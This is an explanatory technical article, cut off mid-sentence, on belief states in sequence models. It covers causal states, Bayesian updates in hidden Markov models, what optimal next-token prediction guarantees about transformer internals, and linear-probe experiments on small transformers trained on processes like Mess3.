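# Belief states in sequence models: what they are and whether transformers learn them from next-token prediction

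## What a belief state is, with the background on transformers

A belief state is a summary of a sequence's past that keeps everything relevant to its future. In chess, for example, a player can tell which continuations of a game are legal from the position on the board and a few extra facts, such as whose turn it is and whether each side may still castle. How the pieces got there doesn't matter. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers wanted machines to act sensibly on noisy measurements, and researchers now apply it to language models.

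Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Their basic training is next-token prediction. The network takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training score depends only on the probability it gave to the actual next token. A belief state covers more, because it determines the probability of every possible continuation. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained this way form belief states anyway, partly because "having a belief state" can mean several things.

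### Sufficient for the whole future

Write $X_{1:t}$ for the tokens so far and $X_{t+1:T}$ for the tokens to come. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, consider a quantity $b_t = g(X_{1:t})$, which some function $g$ computes from the history. They call it a belief state if

$$E[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = E[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

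for every bounded function $f$ of the future. Here $f$ can stand for any question about the future with a numerical answer, for example "1 if the twentieth token from now is a full stop, otherwise 0". Since the equation has to hold for all such questions at once, it amounts to an equality between whole distributions:

$$P(X_{t+1:T} \mid b_t) = P(X_{t+1:T} \mid X_{1:t}).$$

Someone who knows only $b_t$ can forecast as well as someone who knows the entire history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the data that is relevant to the prediction. Sufficiency for the next token alone is a much weaker property, because a summary can give exactly the right odds for the next token and be useless for predicting the one after it.

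The definition also puts no limit on the summary's size, so the condition holds trivially if $g$ copies the history unchanged. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that no summary of the past leaves less uncertainty about the future than the past itself does, and then remark that carrying all of it around is "rather bulky and uncomfortable". A transformer has access to the earlier tokens throughout, so in the loosest sense every transformer has a belief state before any training. The claim that a transformer has a belief state becomes interesting only if we also restrict where the summary sits and how much else it contains.

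### The smallest belief state

Computational mechanics, the field that Shalizi and Crutchfield's paper sets on firm mathematical ground, studies how processes store and use information about their own past. Its central construction yields the smallest possible belief state. Take all possible histories and put two of them in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for every future, of every length. The groups are the causal states of the process. ("Causal" is a strong word for this. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in a deliberately weak sense, for one kind of event regularly following another.)

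Causal states are sufficient by construction, because all histories in a group give the same forecast. They are also minimal. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that any other summary with equal predictive power must subdivide the causal states, apart from exceptions of probability zero. It cannot merge parts of two groups, because that would combine two different forecasts. Anyone who has a belief state can therefore compute the minimal one from it by discarding detail.

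They also prove that the current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, with no need to look at the history again. Suppose two histories are in the same group but end up in different groups after the same extra token $x$. Then some future has different probabilities after the two extended histories. Putting $x$ in front of that future gives a future with different probabilities after the two original histories, which contradicts their being in the same group. A belief state that carries extra detail need not have this property. For instance, one could keep the full history at even-numbered steps and only the causal state at odd-numbered steps. Each of these summaries is sufficient, but an odd-step summary and the next token are not enough to recover the full history for the following even step.

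### Hidden Markov models and the Bayesian update

Most experiments need a process whose true belief states the experimenter can calculate, usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has a set of states. At each step, it moves at random to another state and emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write such a process as one matrix per token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, if it is in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer who knows these matrices can hold a row vector $\eta$ with one probability for each hidden state. When token $x$ arrives, the vector becomes

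$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The multiplication weighs each hidden state by how well it accounts for the token and passes the probability on to the states that come next. The entries of the product add up to the probability that the observer had given to $x$ beforehand, and dividing by that sum makes them add up to one again. This is Bayes' rule, one token at a time. For a process that has long been running, the right belief before any token arrives is the stationary distribution, the share of time that the process spends in each state.

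The vector $\eta$ fits the general definition of a belief state. The probability of any future string $x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n$ equals $\eta\, T^{(x_1)} T^{(x_2)} \cdots T^{(x_n)} \mathbf{1}$, which depends on the past only through $\eta$.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses an HMM with separate tables for emissions and transitions, in which the current state first emits a token and then changes. One might therefore look in a network for a belief about the state that emitted the latest token or a belief about the state that will emit the next one. Only the second matches the network's task of predicting the next token, and the paper takes it as its target. In the matrix form of Shai and colleagues, the update already includes the step to the next state, so $\eta$ is always a belief about the state that will emit the next token.

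### A worked example: Zero-One-Random

Shai and colleagues introduce the idea with a process called Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states. From $S_0$ it emits 0 and moves to $S_1$. From $S_1$ it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, where it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. An observer who joins at an unknown moment knows these rules but not which state the process is in, so their starting belief assigns probability one third to each state.

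Suppose the first token is a 1. It came either from $S_1$, which had probability 1/3 and emits 1 for certain, or from $S_R$, which had probability 1/3 and emits 1 half of the time. The unnormalised weights are 1/3 for having moved on to $S_R$ and 1/6 for having moved on to $S_0$. They add up to 1/2, and dividing gives 2/3 and 1/3. Now let a 0 follow. From $S_0$, with weight 1/3, a 0 is certain and leads to $S_1$. From $S_R$, with weight 2/3, a 0 has probability 1/2 and leads to $S_0$. Both routes come to 1/3, so after "10" the observer gives even odds to $S_0$ and $S_1$ and rules out $S_R$. The same arithmetic gives the belief for every short context:

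| Context | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The empty context, "01" and "10" all give even odds for the next token, so a predictor scored only on that token could treat them alike and do no worse. They differ in the probability that the token after next is a 0. This is 1/2 for the empty context, 1/4 after "10", and 1 after "01", because the next token is then the random bit, which is always followed by a 0. A belief state must therefore distinguish all three contexts.

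Grouping these contexts by their next-token odds alone gives five groups. Using the odds for the next two tokens gives seven, and looking further ahead splits nothing more. Longer contexts add no new beliefs. After "10", one more token settles the phase, and the observer then cycles through the three beliefs that are certain of the current state. A machine with three states can therefore generate the data, but a predictor that starts without knowing the state needs seven belief states. Shai and colleagues point out that prediction is in general more complicated than generation. For many HMMs, including the one in their main experiment, the number of beliefs is infinite.

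The example also shows how much less information a minimal belief state can hold than the full history. A full copy of 300 tokens from Zero-One-Random must store 100 random bits. An observer who has found the phase only needs to know which of three equally common states the process is in, which takes about 1.6 bits however long the sequence has run.

A belief over hidden states is not always minimal. For example, we could split $S_0$ into two copies that both behave as $S_0$ did, with the process entering one copy if the random bit was 0 and the other if it was 1. The visible sequence would have the same statistics, but the belief vector would also record the last random bit, which doesn't help predict later symbols. Infinitely many HMMs produce any given process, so an experimenter who looks for the belief vector inside a network has already chosen one of these HMMs, normally the smallest.

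### Where the idea comes from

Teoh and colleagues trace the idea to a 1965 paper by Striebel on stochastic control, which called the sufficient summary an "information state". *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Åström, also in 1965, with the version that gives a probability to each possible state of the process. It calls the full history, which is the trivial case, the "complete" information state, and any summary that serves the same purpose a "sufficient" one.

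The usual reference in artificial intelligence is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). It is about an agent, such as a robot in an office building, whose movements sometimes fail and whose sensors are sometimes wrong. The paper defines a belief state as a probability distribution over the states of the world. It explains that a single best guess is not enough, because an agent that is lost should act differently from one that is sure of its location, perhaps by looking for a landmark. In one example, an agent is in a row of four cells, the third of which is a recognisable goal. It starts with a belief of one third in each of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief across the four cells is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After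 it tries again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now believes it has probably been east of the goal from the start.

All of this assumes hidden states, but in 2001 Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed predictive state representations, which don't need them. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012; first presented in 2004) starts from a table with a row for every history and a column for every possible future string, called a test. Each cell holds the probability of that test after that history. If the table has rank $k$, every column is a linear combination of $k$ well-chosen columns. The tests for those columns are called core tests, and their probabilities can serve as the state.

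In Zero-One-Random the rank is three, and the strings "0", "1" and "00" can serve as core tests. The process can emit "00" only by producing a random 0 from $S_R$ and then the fixed 0 from $S_0$, so the belief in $S_R$ is twice the probability of "00". The belief in $S_0$ is the probability of "0" minus that of "00", and the belief in $S_1$ is the probability of "1" minus that of "00". The probabilities of these strings and the beliefs about hidden states are therefore two coordinate systems for the same belief state. Singh and colleagues prove that an HMM with $k$ hidden states never needs more than $k$ core tests, and they cite a process with rank three that no finite HMM can reproduce. Nobody knows the hidden states of English, if it has any, but a belief state can still be defined from the distribution over future text alone.

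### World models and belief states

People often ask whether language models have a world model, meaning an internal representation of an environment's states and how they change. A belief state is an estimate of which state the environment is in now. For the robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues, the world model consists of a map of the building and how often the robot's motors fail. This model stays the same from day to day, while the robot's belief state, its estimate of where it is on the map, changes with every step. In an HMM, the matrices $T^{(x)}$ correspond to the world model and $\eta$ is the belief state.

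Shai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inference in a neural network. During training, the network has to learn the structure of the process that produces the data. Afterwards, it has to infer from each new context which state that process is in. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends, while anything it infers about the current sequence must appear in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input. A network can model the process accurately and still misidentify its current state, or identify the state correctly despite errors elsewhere in its model.

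It also matters which system the belief state describes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden bit and two actions. One action replaces the bit with a new coin toss, the other holds it unchanged, and each is followed by a noisy reading of the bit. An observer who must be ready for any sequence of actions needs infinitely many belief states, because evidence about the bit can accumulate without limit over a long run of holds. But if a simple controller chooses the actions and never holds more than twice before resetting the bit, the bit and controller together have only five causal states. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact state learned from recorded behaviour may describe only that behaviour, and leave out what the environment would do under actions that never occurred.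 Transformers train on such records, for instance of games that people played or routes that drivers took, so a belief state that is perfect for the training data can still lack information about moves outside it.

### What a transformer stores

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers with a few dozen entries in small experimental models and many thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes an update for each, and adds it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream.

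Each layer has a part that treats every position separately and a part, attention, that moves information between positions. At position $t$, attention computes a query vector $q_t$. Every position $s$ up to and including $t$ supplies a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The closer the match between query and key, the more of the value flows to position $t$:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} \propto \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

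where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ add up to one. A further linear map takes the result back into the residual stream. The restriction to $s \le t$ stops the network from peeking at the tokens it has to predict. The vector that the last layer leaves at a position is the final hidden state, and from it a linear map followed by a normalisation produces the next-token probabilities. (The word "hidden" does double duty in this literature. The hidden states of an HMM belong to the process that makes the data, and the final hidden state belongs to the network.)

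When a transformer generates text, the software saves the keys and values of all past positions in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Everything that earlier tokens contribute to later predictions passes through this cache. The cache grows with every token, whereas a recurrent network, the older design for sequences, has a state vector $h_t$ of fixed size. The network computes the next state from that vector and the incoming token alone, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, X_{t+1})$. Because it cannot recover information that $h_t$ has dropped, a recurrent network that predicts perfectly at every step must carry a belief state in $h_t$.

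A transformer can wait to distinguish between two pasts until the difference affects its prediction. In Zero-One-Random, its final hidden states after "01" and after "10" could be identical, since the correct next-token probabilities are the same. When the next token arrives, attention can recover the difference from the earlier positions. Here, lookup means predicting in this way, by consulting past positions as needed instead of first compressing them into one state. Training is especially unlikely to force a summary into the final hidden state, because no later position reads it. In every layer, attention takes its keys and values from that layer's input, and the last layer's output is used only to compute the next-token probabilities. Teoh and colleagues infer that ordinary training gives transformers no inherent incentive to compress the past, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient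 Language Modeling* (2026) adds an extra term to the training objective for the same reason. Even without that incentive, training may still produce a belief state because it happens to be a convenient way to predict the next token.

The most common way to test whether a network represents belief states is with a linear probe. The researcher runs the network on many contexts, records an activation vector $a$ for each, and calculates the true belief $b$ for the same contexts. The researcher then uses ordinary regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that make $Wa + c$ as close as possible to $b$, and tests the fit on contexts that were left out of it. Shai and colleagues used this method in the first such experiments on transformers. A probe on the final hidden state can succeed for an uninteresting reason, though. That state must encode the next-token probabilities, and for some processes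 these determine the belief completely, so the probe would find the belief in any network that predicts well. Contexts such as "01" and "10" avoid this problem because they have different beliefs but the same next-token probabilities.

### Five questions for the evidence

"Do transformers learn belief states?" comes apart into at least five questions, and a yes to one of them settles little about the rest.

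1. Is the information present? For the key-value cache as a whole the answer is close to trivial, since the cache is in effect a record of the history. The question has content when someone asks it of particular activations, and asks for the whole future and not just the next token.

2. Does it sit in one vector? A belief could occupy the residual stream at a single position and layer. It could also lie scattered over several layers, or remain in pieces at earlier positions until attention collects them.

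3. Is it compact? A vector from which a probe can read the belief may hold a great deal besides. The strict test is whether histories with the same future lead to the same internal state, as they would if the network had found the causal states.

4. Does it update by a consistent rule? For the minimal belief state, the present state and the next token fix the next state, whatever route led there. A network that works out each position's belief from scratch might get every one of them right on familiar data without containing any such rule, and drift into contradictions on sequences unlike those it trained on.

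5. Does the model use it? A probe can pick up a quantity that plays no part in the network's output. To test for use, an experimenter has to change the supposed belief inside the network and check whether the predictions move to where the new belief would put them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) observes that Shai and colleagues recovered the beliefs almost perfectly and did not run this test on the directions they found. Shai and colleagues themselves wrote that they had established the representation of belief states, and did not yet know whether the network contained a circuit that performs the Bayesian update.

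## What optimal next-token prediction does and does not guarantee

A network that has reached the lowest possible next-token loss gives the correct probabilities for the next token in every context that can occur. Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about whether it must also represent the probabilities of later tokens. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Shai and colleagues showed that transformers minimising this loss "must internally represent" the probabilities of all possible continuations. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that a perfect next-token predictor can lack a belief state in its final hidden state, the vector from which it computes its output. The two claims are mostly about different parts of the network, but the first is also too strong as stated.

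### Why the whole future seems necessary

Shai and colleagues consider two contexts that give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later tokens. After more tokens, the correct next-token odds may differ between the two, and a model that no longer distinguishes them will get at least one wrong. They conclude that to predict well at every position, a model must distinguish all pasts that give different odds for future tokens. A summary of the past that does this is a belief state.

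For a model that has to carry a state forward, this is a theorem. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, call a summary next-step sufficient if it contains everything needed for the best forecast one step ahead. They call it recursively calculable if the current summary and the next token determine the next summary. A summary with both properties is sufficient for the whole future. To see why, write $\eta$ for the summary, $p(x \mid \eta)$ for the next-token probabilities computed from it, and $U(\eta, x)$ for the updated summary. Then

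$$P(x_1 x_2 \mid \text{past}) = p(x_1 \mid \eta)\; p(x_2 \mid U(\eta, x_1)),$$

and each further token adds one more factor of the same kind. The right-hand side depends on the past only through $\eta$.

Shalizi and Shalizi use this to recover causal states from data. Their algorithm first groups histories by their next-token probabilities. It then splits any group whose histories move to different groups when the same token is added, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

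A recurrent network computes each state from the previous state and the latest token, so if it predicts the next token perfectly, its state is a belief state. Shai and colleagues take this result from a corollary by Shalizi and Crutchfield. They call the implication "much less obvious" for transformers, which is more cautious than the later summary of their work suggests. They hypothesize that the belief-state information must be present across the layers of the residual stream at each position.

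### A perfect predictor with no belief state at the output

Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues uses a tiny data set of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The first token is a coin toss, the second is always C, and the third repeats the first. The best possible predictor loses one bit on the first token and nothing afterwards. The proof consists of writing down such a predictor, with a final vector of only two numbers:

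| Context | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (−1, −1) | A or B, even odds |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

Suppose a sequence starts with A or B, the next token is always C, and the first token determines whether the sequence ends in A or B. A transformer can make correct predictions even if it represents the initial A and B with the same vector, although that vector alone doesn't show how the sequence will end. After C, the transformer can look up the first token to predict the ending. A recurrent network with the same state for A and B would also reach the same state after AC and BC, so it couldn't tell which ending to predict.

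The construction works for any process, using a final vector that contains only the next-token probabilities. This vector is a belief state only if those probabilities determine the probabilities of all longer continuations, as they do for some processes. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example in which someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. The first coin gives A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If $p$ is the current probability that the first coin was picked, the next toss gives A with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. After AAB, $p$ is 0.8 and the probability of another A is 0.68. We can solve for $p$ from the 0.68, and $p$ determines the probability of every future string. Any perfect next-token predictor for this process therefore has a belief state at its output, whatever its architecture.

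Theorem 3 proves only that, for some distribution, some perfect next-token predictor has no belief state at its output. Hu and colleagues summarise it as a limitation of next-token predictors in general, which is more than they prove. In their own example, a predictor with different vectors for A and B, both of which decode to C, has exactly the same loss as one that uses a single vector for both. Which one a model learns therefore depends on the architecture and on how training proceeds. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so some trace of the latest token may well survive to the last layer because nothing removes it.

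The size of the vocabulary also matters, because the final vector affects the prediction only through one score per token. In the main experiment of Shai and colleagues, the residual stream has 64 dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, so the vector can vary in about 60 directions without affecting the prediction, which leaves plenty of room for a belief. A large language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so different final vectors generally produce different probabilities. If such a model predicted perfectly, contexts with identical next-token odds would need to have identical final vectors, and Theorem 3 would describe what must happen whenever those contexts have different futures. But exact ties are probably rare in real text, and small differences in the odds might carry a lot of information about what comes later.

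### Predicting several tokens separately

Hu and colleagues show that training a network to predict further ahead doesn't guarantee a belief state either if it predicts each future token separately. In the setting of Theorem 4, the model has a separate output for each distance $j$, which gives $P(x_{t+j} \mid x_{1:t})$. Their data set has four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters are always the same after D and always different after S.

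After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. The correct outputs for one and two steps ahead are therefore the same in both contexts, and a perfect model may use the same vector for both. Its loss is as low as possible, at one bit for each of the first two tokens and zero for the last. (The printed proof incorrectly gives two bits per token.) But sampling the next two letters from this vector would produce AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, even though two of these pairs are impossible in each context.

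The vector does not encode the dependence between the two letters. Adding outputs for greater distances would not help, because each output covers only one token. A single output for the pair would distinguish D from S. Ordinary next-token prediction also gets the pair right, but only one letter at a time. Once the first letter has arrived, the model can attend to the earlier D or S to predict the second.

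### Where the information has to be

In the ACA and BCB example, the final vector after A no longer encodes the A, but the vector entering the first layer at that position does, since it comes directly from the token. Together, the layers at that position contain all the information needed to predict the future, as the hypothesis of Shai and colleagues requires, so the example doesn't contradict it. They expect that distinctions with no effect on the next token can disappear before the output, and in their RRXOR experiment they found the beliefs only by combining several layers. Hu and colleagues describe that work as having found a "non-compact representation" of belief states.

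A slightly longer example is a problem for the hypothesis. Suppose the two sequences are ACCA and BCCB. The third token is always C, so the model can predict it at the second position without encoding there whether the first token was A or B. Predicting the fourth token does require the first, but attention at the third position can fetch it directly from the first position.

A transformer can predict as well as one likes without having a belief state at the second position, even when all its layers are combined. Transformers run several attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The construction uses two heads whose values are equal and opposite. At the second position, both heads distribute their attention identically, so their contributions cancel exactly and the residual stream there contains nothing about A or B in any layer. At the third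 position they distribute their attention differently, so part of the first token's value gets through and the network can predict the last token. The hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about every optimal transformer, but it may still be true of the transformers that training produces.

A weaker guarantee does hold for every optimal transformer, which is that its key-value cache and current final vector together form a belief state. They are recursively calculable because the transformer can compute everything at a new position from the new token and the cache. If its predictions are perfect, the cache and vector are also next-step sufficient, and Shalizi and Shalizi show that these two properties are enough for a belief state. This is little evidence of compression, because the cache can preserve the entire history. The final vector alone would be a belief state if it also followed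 its own update rule, and Teoh and colleagues add such a rule to the training objective.

Chedid adds a constraint on how information moves through the layers. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so the vectors at all positions together can't contain more information about the next token than those one layer earlier. A layer can, however, move information to the position where it will be used and put it into a form that the output can use. The input to the first layer contains the complete history, spread over the positions, while the last layer only has to contain the next-token odds. If a transformer forms a compact belief state, the layers in between are the natural place to look for it.

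### When a short window is enough

For many processes, a predictor that relies on lookup doesn't have to look back very far. Engineers call the procedure that updates a belief with each new measurement a filter. A filter is stable if two observers who start with different beliefs and then see the same tokens eventually come to agree. If they do so quickly, an observer who started from an arbitrary belief only $M$ tokens ago now has almost the same belief as one who has seen every token, so the belief is nearly a function of the last $M$ tokens.

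*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) bounds next-token error. Data is non-Markovian when no fixed number of recent tokens is guaranteed to contain everything relevant, as is usually the case when an HMM produces the data. The paper assumes that there are finitely many hidden states and that every observation has at least some minimum probability in each of them.

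The bound uses the Dobrushin coefficient, a measure of how much a random step erases. Take two hidden states and compare their probabilities for the next state. For each possible next state, keep the smaller of the two probabilities, and add these up. The coefficient $\delta_T$ is the lowest total for any pair. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if some two states have no successor in common. The coefficient $\delta_Q$ is the same quantity for the tokens that the states emit. If $P$ is the next-token distribution given the full history and $P^M$ the one given the last $M$ tokens, then

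$$E\,\lVert P - P^M \rVert_{TV} \le \alpha^M, \qquad \alpha = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_Q),$$

where the distance on the left is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P^M$ assign to the same event.

Suppose a process has three hidden states in a cycle. At each step, it moves to the next state with probability 5/9, stays in the current state with probability 2/9, and moves to the remaining state with probability 2/9. Each state emits its own token with probability 2/3 and each of the other two tokens with probability 1/6. Then $\delta_T$ is 2/3, $\delta_Q$ is 1/2, and $\alpha$ is 1/2. Predictions based on the last ten tokens differ from those based on the full history by less than 0.001 on average.

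Akman and colleagues extend the bound to hidden processes in which the next state depends on the last $N$ states. The exponent becomes $M/N$, rounded down, and $\alpha$ refers to blocks of $N$ steps. They also cover stationary ergodic sources, which are roughly those whose statistics do not change over time and can be estimated from one long run. For these sources, they show that the error still goes to zero as the window grows, but they give no general rate of convergence.

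The bound guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is 1 or more, which happens even in some easy cases. For example, Zero-One-Random moves through its states in a fixed order, so $\delta_T$ is 0, but any three consecutive tokens identify the phase. This process also violates the assumption that every token has a minimum probability. For cyclic processes with noisy emissions, Akman and colleagues show that a weaker form of stability is enough for the error to vanish.

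The proof by Akman and colleagues constructs a transformer that achieves this accuracy. Each of the first $M$ layers copies one token of the window to the last position, and one more layer maps the whole window to its next-token distribution. With three possible tokens and a window of ten, this last layer has to store distributions for 59,049 windows. They call the function it implements a lookup table. The network does not merge windows that have the same distribution over future tokens, and it has no rule for updating a state. Its predictions are still almost as good as those of an ideal Bayesian observer, so high accuracy on such data is not evidence of a compact belief state.

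In the title of Akman and colleagues' paper, "optimally trained" means that they use dynamic programming to find the best weights on a coarse grid. Transformers ordinarily learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss and isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. The paper's main theorem for HMMs also requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the window. Its experiments are very small, with two-layer networks and contexts of two tokens in the standard setting. One sweep over 36 combinations of $\delta_T$ and $\delta_Q$ took 90 hours. In that sweep, the average test loss was 1.26 in the quarter of the grid with low $\alpha$ and 2.84 in the quarter with high $\alpha$, or 2.42 without one outlier. The lowest loss of all came from the fully deterministic process, for which $\alpha$ is 2, so a process can evidently be easy to predict without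 forgetting anything.

A predictor limited to a fixed window can also be accurate on average but fail in some contexts. Shalizi and Shalizi test their algorithm on the even process, which repeatedly emits either an A or a pair of Bs, with equal probability. Runs of B between two As therefore always have even length. After the first A, the minimal belief state is a single bit that records whether the current run of Bs has odd or even length so far. A window of 20 tokens is enough to determine this bit if it contains an A. About once in a thousand positions ($2^{-10}$), the window contains only Bs, and the predictor gives B a probability of 2/3 when the correct value is either 1/2 or 1.

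Averaged over all positions, this mistake raises the loss by about 0.00025 bits per token. The unavoidable uncertainty of the process is 2/3 of a bit per token, so the difference would be hard to see in a loss curve. To find out whether a network tracks the bit or reads a window, an experimenter would have to test it on unusually long runs of B.

### Attention as a Bayesian estimate

Attention takes a weighted average, and so does Bayesian inference. Chedid works out when the two coincide. Suppose that exactly one accessible position $s$ is the relevant source for the current position, and that the query $q$ is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on that position's key $k_s$, with variance $\sqrt{d}$ in each direction. The likelihood of the query is then proportional to

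$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_s\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert k_s\rVert^2}{2\sqrt d}\right).$$

The first factor on the right is the usual attention score. If the prior over positions cancels the second factor, or if all keys have the same length and the prior is uniform, the posterior probabilities of the positions equal the attention weights. If the information sought also has mean $v_s$ when position $s$ is the source, regardless of the query, then attention outputs the posterior mean of that information, which is the best estimate under squared error.

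This falls well short of a belief state. The probabilities are over positions to read from, whereas a belief over an HMM is over the hidden states of the process. A mean can also discard information that the prediction needs. If the value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean is 0, so a later layer that needs the square will compute 0, even though the square is always 1. Chedid does not claim that trained attention heads satisfy the assumptions, and presents this as the main gap in the analysis.

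The paper's standard for a good summary $S_t$ is "predictive sufficiency", which requires $P(X_{t+1} \mid S_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t})$. Despite the name, this covers only the next token, so it is the same property that Shalizi and Shalizi call next-step sufficiency. Chedid uses a decomposition from earlier work by Silva and colleagues to show what a failure costs. Let $p^*$ be the correct next-token distribution given the full context, $p^S$ the best one available from the summary, and $\hat p$ the network's actual prediction. The average loss above the minimum is

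$$E\,D(p^* \,\Vert\, \hat p) = I(X_{t+1}; X_{1:t} \mid S_t) + E\,D(p^S \,\Vert\, \hat p),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra loss from predicting with the second distribution when the first is correct. The term $I$ measures what the full context would still add to the summary, and the last term measures how badly the output layer uses the summary it has. If two equally likely contexts have next-token odds of 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.9 but share a summary, the missing distinction costs 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An output of 0.6 to 0.4 instead of even odds adds another 0.020.

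The formula gives a loss of zero for the counterexamples of Hu and colleagues. After the first token of ACA or BCB, the shared vector loses no information about the next token, which is C in both cases. If the entire future replaces $X_{t+1}$ in the information term, the same vector loses one bit. In the example with D and S, the loss is zero for each of the next two letters separately but one bit for the pair. Next-token training penalises the lack of that bit only at a later position. The gradient from that penalty can flow back through attention to the earlier position's keys and values, and so change what its lower layers store, but it never reaches that position's final vector.

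## Probing transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Theory leaves open whether training gives a transformer a belief state, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. Small transformers trained on sequences from a known HMM are the easiest to check. Shai and colleagues started this line of work with an experiment on a process called Mess3.

### Mess3 and its fractal

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token that depends on the resulting state. Each state emits its most likely token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

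An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and a second A raises the first to 0.975. If a B follows the first A instead, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, because the process may have changed state or one of the two tokens may have been unusual.

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by a fixed rule. The rule for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one that reaches almost to the first corner, and the rules for B and C do the same for the other corners. Each further token squeezes everything again, so each small triangle contains smaller ones. The beliefs for all possible contexts therefore form a fractal. An experimenter can calculate this shape from Bayes' rule and the HMM's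 parameters, without training a network. The fractal is useful for the experiment because a probe is unlikely to reproduce its fine detail by accident.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. They trained it for a million steps, each on 64 newly generated sequences. Only 59,049 different sequences of ten tokens exist, so the network saw each one more than a thousand times on average. The experiment therefore shows how a network represents familiar contexts, but provides little evidence about how it would handle new ones.

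After training the network, the researchers ran every possible input through it and recorded the last layer's 64-number output vector at each position. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the three exact probabilities from each vector. Plotting the probe's output for all contexts reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine structure. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the predicted probabilities were typically off by about 0.02.

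They also ran three controls. First, they repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved at different points in training. The fractal emerged gradually from a shapeless cloud, and the probe's error fell along with the next-token loss. Second, they fitted the probe on a random 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%. The error hardly changed across a thousand such splits. Third, they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which kept the fractal's points but broke the link between each point and its context. The probe then put every context in the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess without any information about the belief.

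*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same shuffling test to rule out the possibility that the linear map is flexible enough to fit any target, which a good fit on held-out data does not rule out by itself. The test doesn't show whether the network learned the beliefs, though. Beliefs depend on recent tokens, so a probe can recover some information about the beliefs from any network whose activations carry traces of those tokens, even an untrained one. Only the comparison across training addresses this.

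### What Mess3 cannot show

In Mess3, the odds for the next token reveal the belief completely. If $b_k$ is the probability of the state whose favourite token is $k$, the transition and emission probabilities give

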